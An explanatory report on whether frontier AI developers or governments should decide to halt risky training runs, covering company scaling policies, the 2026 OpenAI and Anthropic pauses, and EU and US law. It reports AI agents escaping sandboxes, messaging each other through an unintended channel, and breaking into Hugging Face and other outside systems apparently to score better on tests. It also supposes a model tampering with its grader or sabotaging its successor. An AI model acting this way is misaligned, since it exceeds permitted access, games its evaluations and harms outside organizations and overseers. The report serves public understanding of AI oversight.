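# Who should be responsible for halting risky AI training runs: developers or governments

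## What does it mean to halt a training run, and what does responsibility for it include?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. Halting a run means stopping it partway, or not starting it, until stated conditions are met. Only a handful of companies, known as frontier developers, might have to do this. They train models at or near the highest existing level of capability, and they include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

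Halting a training run was mostly hypothetical until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its models broke into another company's servers. In November, Anthropic put off training its next model. Both companies made the decision themselves. Whether companies should keep that power, hand it to governments or share it depends partly on what exactly a halt stops and what people mean by responsibility.

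### From raw data to release

A model is a network of simple processing units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between these units, called weights, which store what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages that overlap in practice.

After collecting and cleaning the data, developers pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

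The next stage is post-training, especially reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems, and the training software rewards good results, which makes the behavior that produced them more likely. In many tasks the model works as an agent, running code and using tools over many steps inside an isolated virtual computer, or sandbox. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. A rule that covered only pretraining would therefore miss an increasingly important source of capability gains.

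During a training run, engineers save copies of the model's weights, known as checkpoints. They can test a checkpoint for dangerous abilities or bad behavior and then continue, change something or stop. A halted run can resume from the last checkpoint, so the company loses time and the use of its chips but keeps most of the work already done.

Employees and their AI agents begin using the model inside the company after training, or sometimes shortly before it ends. Outsiders know little about this stage, called internal deployment. The last stage is release, either through an app or programming interface or by publishing the weights, which nobody can recall afterward.

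A developer can stop before pretraining, partway through it, before reinforcement learning, or at any later checkpoint. Once the run is complete, the developer can still refuse to use the model internally, to let it work on its successor, or to release it, but these refusals don't count as halting the run.

### Delays, pacing, release blocks and shutdowns

A halt differs from a delay in that it lasts until a condition is met, rather than until a set date. In practice the two overlap. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, reports that Anthropic has moved pretraining from November to January and will delay it further if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then. The company itself will judge whether that condition is met.

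OpenAI's case was more mixed. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaved as intended and stayed responsive to human oversight. That hold is a halt in the strict sense, although the announcement sets no measurable test for ending it. Smaller runs continued, so OpenAI did more than slow down but did not stop all training.

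Pacing means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), insisted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced the delay and also called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". The two positions are compatible because one can oppose a general stop and still hold back a particular run.

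A release block keeps a finished model from outside users but doesn't stop training. The developer can still use the model internally and immediately start training a bigger one. Many laws and proposals go no further than blocking release, so it matters whether a politician who promises to "stop dangerous AI" means halting the training run or blocking the release.

Shutting down a running model is different from halting its training. It stops the model from acting and leaves the weights on disk. In reinforcement learning the distinction nearly disappears, because the model has to act to learn, and cutting off its tools can stop the training as well. After the July break-in, OpenAI cut off frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet through their tools. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely restart.

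### Why a model can do harm before anyone outside uses it

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that testing powerful AI just before release is not early enough. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, points to three dangers that exist before release: outsiders may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, and the model may pursue goals nobody gave it. Car makers can wait until just before sale to crash-test a car because an unsold car endangers almost nobody.

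Ending internal use of a model ends the risks of that use, but halting a training run does not undo the training so far, and a thief can still take the weights. A halt late in a run therefore requires strong security, and halting before a run begins is more valuable than halting near the end.

AI agents have already escaped a test environment and broken into an outside platform. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to reinforcement learning runs for research models in May and June. On May 12, an agent left a note in a software store that was not meant to carry messages, asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent reached the open internet. In July, during tests of hacking skill, agents running one of these models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, apparently to score better on the test. Blocking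 the release of these models would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI did not intend to release them.

Other developers have had milder versions of the same trouble. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta separately described similar escapes in internal testing, and that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in those months. It concludes that they plausibly could start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to remove. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt in the July incident and that the economic cost was minimal, but he fears a similarly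 misaligned group of agents with greater abilities.

A developer can also use an unreleased model to build the next one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable models with less and less human work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* raises the possibility that a model doing such research could sabotage the research and align its successor to itself. Halting the first training run afterward would then be too late, because the harm would begin in the next one.

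### Five tasks inside one word

Responsibility for halting a dangerous training run can include several jobs: detecting the danger, deciding to stop, carrying out the stop, deciding whether the run may resume, and answering for the result. Carrying out the stop requires access to the machines. Answering for the result includes accountability for continuing a run that should have been stopped or stopping one for no good reason. Saying that a company or a government "is responsible" does not specify which of these jobs it has.

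Suppose a company, Tern, is six weeks into reinforcement learning on a new model. An evaluator from an outside nonprofit, working on site, tests a checkpoint and finds that the model has been tampering with the software that grades it. She tells Tern and a national regulator. The regulator orders a halt. Tern rents its chips, so engineers at the cloud provider suspend the job that night. Three weeks later Tern presents new test results, and a scientific panel with the final say on restarts lets training resume. The following spring the finished model wrecks a hospital's records, and a court orders Tern to pay.

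Five bodies each did one of the jobs. This arrangement can easily fail. If the evaluator's contract lets her speak only to Tern's managers, the regulator never hears what she found. If the regulator's powers cover only releases, its order has no effect for months. If nobody has said who may approve a restart, Tern's engineers may reasonably assume that they can.

The tasks can also fall to different people within a single company. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed. In a sense, the company had detected the problem, but no one was in a position to decide what to do about it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

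A duty to act also differs from blame afterward. A duty specifies in advance who must stop the run if a test gives a certain result, whereas blame can fall on someone who had no power to decide. In the invented case, the panel approved the restart and Tern paid. Some might call that unfair to Tern, while others might say that Tern chose to build the model and earned the money from it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary of Amodei's proposals for legislation, reports that he would keep companies open to civil suits even under regulation. If official approval shielded a company from those suits, it would have less reason to look for dangers that the regulator had missed.

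### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the best-known call for a halt on March 22, 2023. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it did not mean a pause on all AI research or on systems already on the market.

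The request did not fully cover the five tasks. It classed every training run above GPT-4 as too risky, whatever tests might show, so there was no need to detect risk in individual runs. It set the earliest date for a restart but did not name anyone to decide whether training could resume.

More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter. When Fortune (2023) covered it on March 29, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. The six months passed without a joint pause or a moratorium.

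One reason was that the fallback, a government moratorium, had little legal or practical support. *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a reply from the Brookings Institution, accepted that companies may set their own pace but argued that no federal or state body had clear legal authority to order a moratorium. It added that enforcement would depend on companies' own reports, that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, and that nobody would agree on what to do when the six months ended. The detection argument seems weaker for the largest runs because they use so many chips. Disagreement over what to do next is a problem for any halt without a stated condition for ending it.

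Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post about a debate held later in 2023, says the organizers could find no one to argue for the letter's six-month pause, though many participants had signed the letter. Most thought the labs needed more than six months to prepare for their next big run anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress might resume with a jump. The most careful companies would also be the most likely to comply, and so would lose the most ground.

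The alternatives they preferred put different people in charge. In a "surgical" pause, the leading lab pauses just before models become dangerous and uses its lead over rivals to do safety work. It could in principle do this alone. A "regulatory" pause lasts until a government agency is ready to supervise frontier models. A total stop requires many governments to cooperate and restrict chips. Others in the debate opposed any pause, partly because they expected the work to move to less careful places.

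Amodei now says a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He runs one of the companies that would have had to stop under the letter's proposal, but several independent participants in the 2023 debate made a similar point about timing.

In 2025 the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. It has drawn over 134,000 signatures. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which Axios describes as urging Washington to back an international framework that could throttle development. The employees appealed directly to the government, whereas the 2023 letter had asked companies first. They said that competition kept any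 one lab from slowing down alone.

### Four ways to divide the work

Most proposals resemble one of four ways of dividing responsibility, which differ mainly in who decides to stop a run and who decides to resume it. In all four, the developer or its cloud provider carries out the stop, because their engineers control the machines.

| Task | Developer alone | Developer under outside audit | Government in emergencies only | Government approval in advance |
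|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect danger | Developer | Developer and outside assessor | Developer, plus whatever the government learns | Developer supplies evidence; regulator checks it |
| Decide to stop | Developer | Developer, with the assessor watching | Developer; government if danger is serious and immediate | Regulator, by refusing or withdrawing approval |
| Carry out the stop | Developer | Developer | Developer, under orders if necessary | Developer |
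| Decide to resume | Developer | Developer, after the assessor reports | Whoever stopped the run | Regulator |
| Answer for the result | Developer | Developer; assessor for its own findings | Developer; officials for their orders | Developer; regulator for its approvals |

When only the developer is in charge, the people who know the run best can act within minutes, with at most the company's published safety policy to guide them. Outsiders have to take much of it on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on Anthropic's delay, complains that nobody outside saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It concedes that Anthropic's stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, had disclosed a delay. This disclosure is some evidence that the delay was real, but not that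 it was long enough.

Outside audits let others observe the developer but leave it the decision to halt a run. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company's systems and staff, and has committed Anthropic to accepting them. The value of an audit depends on its terms, and a company that can dismiss its auditor without anyone knowing is close to deciding alone. In METR's 2026 pilot, companies could withdraw silently before approving the use of their non-public information. METR also says that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment.

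Under emergency powers, developers train without asking permission, and the government may order a stop when danger is serious and immediate. This places little burden on ordinary work, but the government has to learn of the danger in time. In the July incident, agents found Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and held passwords and keys for its production systems by July 12. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own models only on July 20. An official relying on public announcements would not have known to act until the worst was over.

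Under licensing, or approval in advance, a run is forbidden until a regulator allows it, so the developer has to make the case for safety before training begins. In the 2023 debate, David Manheim suggested a monitoring agency modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, with a fast track for small models and close scrutiny of frontier ones. Astral Codex Ten predicted that such a regulator would prevent a lot of good along with the bad, a tradeoff worth making only if one thinks the danger is very great.

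A law could mix these. According to Diario TI, Amodei's outline combines embedded evaluators and mandatory testing with a regulator that could block a release, a training run or internal use when the risk is unacceptable. A qualified agency would set the capability thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values for them in the essay.

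## What have developers promised about stopping, and have they stopped?

Frontier developers have published rules for stopping themselves since 2023. Anthropic wrote the first set, and in February 2026 it withdrew its firm promise to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training later that year. Executives decided to do so after an incident or on their own initiative, apparently not because a test result required it.

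### How an if-then commitment works

Most of the rules are if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a stated action if a model crosses a stated threshold. The company first names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, then tests its models for that ability during and after training. If a model has it, the company must add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or better protection against theft of the model's weights. If the safeguards are not ready, the company must hold back the model's release until they are, and some promises also require it to hold back further development.

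In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was inspired by American biosafety standards for laboratories and sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), a Spanish-language account of Bloomberg's reporting, explains the two levels that mattered most in the early years. A level 2 model may give instructions for a biological weapon, but unreliably or in no more detail than a web search would. A level 3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use one.

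In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help people make such weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was weaker than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. The policy worked as intended, but it only delayed a release by a few days and did not halt a training run.

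### From a duty to pause to the freedom to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy also covered training. The company promised to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever it could build them before it could meet the safeguards for their level. This promise was easier to make because the company had deliberately left the safeguards for level 4 and above largely undefined.

Anthropic started changing the policy well before 2026. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It also lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need level 3 safeguards.

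Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out another change. In 2023 Anthropic had promised that by the time it reached level 3, it would define level 4 and the tests that would give early warning of it. When Claude Opus 4 came out, the policy contained general thresholds for level 4 but not those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and said the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Each of these changes has a reasonable defense, but Anthropic could change the rules it had to follow.

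On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported in the policy's public version history that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

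The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it commits to itself is widest for models that could greatly speed up AI research, making two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody, not even a team backed by a leading state, could do catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for trouble, assess the model's alignment, and publish reports. Its plan does not require it to stop training if it cannot make the argument.

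In an appendix about competitors, Anthropic keeps a conditional form of the old promise. It will follow the industry recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, and it will delay dangerous development if it has a significant lead.

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post accompanying the new version. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had arrived by the time they finished. Governments had not intervened as the company had hoped. There were also some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. RAND, a research organization, had described security good enough to stop the most capable states as "currently not possible".

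Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this had not yet happened.

There is a good case for the change. A company that cannot keep a promise will be tempted to define the thresholds so that it never crosses them. Anthropic admits it could have written easy requirements for the higher levels, but it chose to acknowledge the problem instead. It also promised more disclosure, through a Risk Report published every three to six months. The report must cover unreleased models if the company is using them for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and it must give the company's reasoning on whether the benefits of training and deploying its models justify the risks.

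In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz values the risk reports published so far, partly because they often embarrass the companies. But he doubts that reports can do much by themselves, and expects that a developer acting in bad faith could easily game them. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to conditional promises altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Anthropic would reply that stopping alone might not delay anything, so the two sides disagree about facts as much as about morals.

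Of Anthropic's reasons, inconclusive test results seem the hardest to address. A law covering every developer would remove the worry about rivals, but the regulator would have the same inconclusive results. Anthropic itself concludes that, ultimately, third parties should probably decide whether a developer's safety arguments are good enough.

Some readers found the new text unclear. In version 3.1, dated April 2, 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, though it is no longer required to pause under stated conditions. Version 3.3, effective May 26, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons but did not restore that requirement.

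Amodei has since made a broader promise, writing in the November essay that the company believes AI can be built safely, but "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This covers training but includes no threshold, test or deadline. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why the company would notice that it was wrong, or why it would then stop.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

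Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments brokered at a summit in Seoul. The companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. The commitment covers training as well as release, but each company chose its own thresholds, and breaking the pledge carried no penalty.

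The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the firmest language on halting. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability in biology or hacking needs safeguards before release. A Critical model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. Such a model needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

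The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mainly covers deployment. The company reviews the case for safety before releasing a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds. For models that could automate AI research, it also reviews it before large-scale internal use. If the available safeguards are not enough, the company may pause further development but does not have to.

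| | Anthropic (version 3.0, February 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must development stop? | Only in some cases that depend on rivals | Yes, at the Critical threshold, until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | No, but the company may choose to stop |
| Who decides? | Executives, who report to the board and a trust | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from a staff safety group | Internal councils |
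| What lets the company relax the rule? | Rivals not following similar rules | A rival releasing a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Other developers not adopting similar rules |

All three companies have thus reserved the right to do less if their competitors do less. Under OpenAI's own conditions, it must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI makes that judgment itself, and it also decides whether a model has reached the Critical threshold.

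### What boards, committees and trusts can order

A company's board can generally tell its executives to stop a training run, as it can with any other project. Bodies set up specifically for safety have narrower powers.

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can examine the executives' safety decisions, and the full board can reverse them. In October 2025, during its restructuring, OpenAI agreed on terms for the committee with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee can demand safeguards, including a halt to a model's release, but its power to order a halt covers only release, not training.

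Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and were given the power to choose a majority of its directors. In April 2026, version 3.2 of the scaling policy let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and veto the choice of reviewers, and entitled it to regular briefings. None of these powers lets the trustees stop a training run. They could in principle replace directors, who could replace the chief executive, but this would be slow when a run lasts only weeks or months.

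Google DeepMind relies on councils inside Google. They can refuse to approve a plan, but they answer to the same management that wants the model.

All of these bodies depend on staff to tell them about problems. OpenAI's leaders handled a security incident in July without knowing how serious their staff's findings from May were. A committee with full power to halt training would not have helped unless someone had told it about those findings.

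### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Five of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) train frontier models, and the sixth, Nvidia, makes AI chips. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

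The accord gives a direct answer to the question of who is responsible. According to Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, which quotes the document at length, the signatories believe that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company commits to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training as well as deployment, and that keep it from hacking into other systems.
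2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The layers mostly detect danger. Because they cover training, they reach further than a pre-release test would. But the accord sets no capability threshold, and it requires companies to fix problems but not to halt a run in the meantime. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board.

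The accord also has no penalties. Its signatories called it "morally binding" and said it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Trump described the approach as self-policing, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

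Officials met the signatories two months later, on December 3, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the schedule they agreed on. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by December 31, 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. Anthropic's postponed pretraining run could start in January, before the committee's first review.

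### Releases held back and training stopped

Several of the best-known cases of restraint were delayed releases. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. In a later post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. On September 28, OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. These decisions are good evidence that companies will sometimes give up money and market position for safety, but not that they will stop building a model.

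OpenAI has stopped training at least twice. The press and the company described the summer pause differently. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. Harrison Dupré (2026) used the stronger word "halts" in the headline *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs Emerging*. OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Both descriptions are partly accurate, because OpenAI stopped some of its training and let smaller runs continue.

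On September 14, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that slowing the pace of AI did not mean stopping, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026). Within two weeks, the company had again stopped training its most capable models. UNIAN's *OpenAI призупинила навчання новітніх ШІ-моделей через втрату контролю над ними*, a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian, says that agents had been leaving their isolated test environments and getting into outside systems, including an Australian government agency's website. OpenAI said it would resume training once it had added safeguards, and might need to pause again if new problems appeared.

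This second halt may have been broader. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written digest of a story in The Verge, says the halt began on September 20 and also covered evaluations and any use of the models with tools. The digest is weak evidence for the exact scope, but that scope would make sense because the July break-in happened during a test of hacking skill, and pausing only training would have left the same danger in place.

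OpenAI's willingness to stop again in September counts in its favor, but the halt also suggests that the company had restarted too early or fixed the wrong things. After the July incident, OpenAI chose the remedies, decided when they were sufficient, and resumed. Within about two months, its agents were breaking into outside systems again. The decision to resume may therefore need an outside check at least as much as the decision to stop.

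KTVU lists hacks of outside organizations by models from three other developers, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but mentions no pause in training after any of them. When Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs, it found that Claude had hacked three organizations. Those cases may have been too minor to justify stopping. The companies' frameworks offer little help in deciding whether they were, because their thresholds mostly concern what a model can do rather than what it has done.

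### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is unusual because no accident forced it. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei explains that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It wanted the extra time mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

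Anthropic used the time to work on safety and security. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable have moved to safety, security, monitoring and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are following them. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computer clusters, which makes the weights harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

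Much of Anthropic's other work continued, including smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledges will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. Investors do not seem to have seen the delay as expensive. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

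The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its model of AI development to estimate the effect of delaying one training run by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and adds that the model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

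The estimate is so low because research and development continue during the delay. A pretraining run turns the company's current methods into a model. If researchers keep improving those methods while they wait, the run that starts in January can be better than the one planned for November, and the company recovers most of the lost time. AI is also speeding up that research. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI.

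The two figures measure different things, so both may be about right. Anthropic postponed one run by six weeks, and the forecasters expect this to delay danger by two to three days. Their estimate depends on a model of how AI research will speed up, which nobody can yet check against events. It also leaves out Anthropic's stated purpose for the delay. If the extra weeks prevent a theft of the weights, they will have been worth far more than two or three days. But the delay gives the rest of the world very little extra time to prepare.

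### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced a measure that received less attention. Whenever Anthropic finishes a model that goes beyond the existing frontier, its researchers will wait 14 days before using it to help develop more powerful successors. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait longer, starting at 60 to 90 days.

Häggström finds the offered 14-day wait absurdly small. If six more generations of Claude separate the present from a model that nobody can control, and all progress stops during each wait, the six waits would delay that model by 84 days. Häggström thinks there may be fewer than six generations left.

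Lifland is more positive, even though the forecasters' assumptions lead to smaller estimates. If Anthropic kept to the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the forecasters expect it would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The effect is several times that of the six-week delay, because the wait applies to every new frontier model and slows the process by which each model helps build the next. The rule also gives the company practice at withholding a finished model from its own researchers.

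Whether the wait has this effect depends on how strictly Anthropic applies it. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as exempt work and what counts as work on capabilities. A better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning, for example, could serve both. Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic could in principle check these decisions, but Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not yet given such evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.

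## What can governments already order a developer to stop?

No government is publicly known to have ordered a developer to halt a training run. The closest case came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two finished models offline within hours. Current laws mostly deal with models that companies offer to customers. A few emergency powers could in theory be used to stop a run in progress, but legislators wrote them for wars, shortages and disasters.

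### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most developed rules for frontier models. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission may therefore hear about a run before it ends, but the notice is not a request for permission.

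Developers of these models must assess and reduce risks. These include the risk of AI acting outside human control, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Article 55 of the Act covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. It also requires developers to document their safety tests and report serious incidents.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If an evaluation raises serious concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not list an order to stop training among these measures. A withdrawal order would not affect how a company trains,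 though a demand to reduce risk might.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the Act, goes further. Its signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to reduce those risks first. This is the closest thing in Europe to a duty to halt. It resembles the companies' own if-then commitments, except that a regulator can ask to see the reasoning. The company still chooses its own standard for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets it.

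Whether the Act applies to training at all is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to assess the risks of development. One reading is that a developer who brings a model to market must have managed its risks from the start. Commission guidelines from 2025 support this reading, since they treat a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run. Under this reading, the hardest case is a research model that the company never intends to sell, like the ones OpenAI was training before the Hugging Face break-in.

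That break-in and three intrusions by Anthropic's Claude have made this a current question. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* traces the Claude cases to a testing partner, Irregular, whose misconfigured environment gave the model real internet access. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the European Commission's questions on November 24. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, though the Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

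Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's Italian report, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the escapes instead as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

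The official's reading would give companies a reason to contain their models better. But it would not help the Commission with a dangerous run still contained on the company's own computers, because the Act would apply only after containment failed.

### American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. The first two rely on disclosure.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.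 They also regularly send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally, so the state gets some information about models that aren't available outside the company.

No California official can stop a training run under this law. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is little compared with the cost of a leading model.

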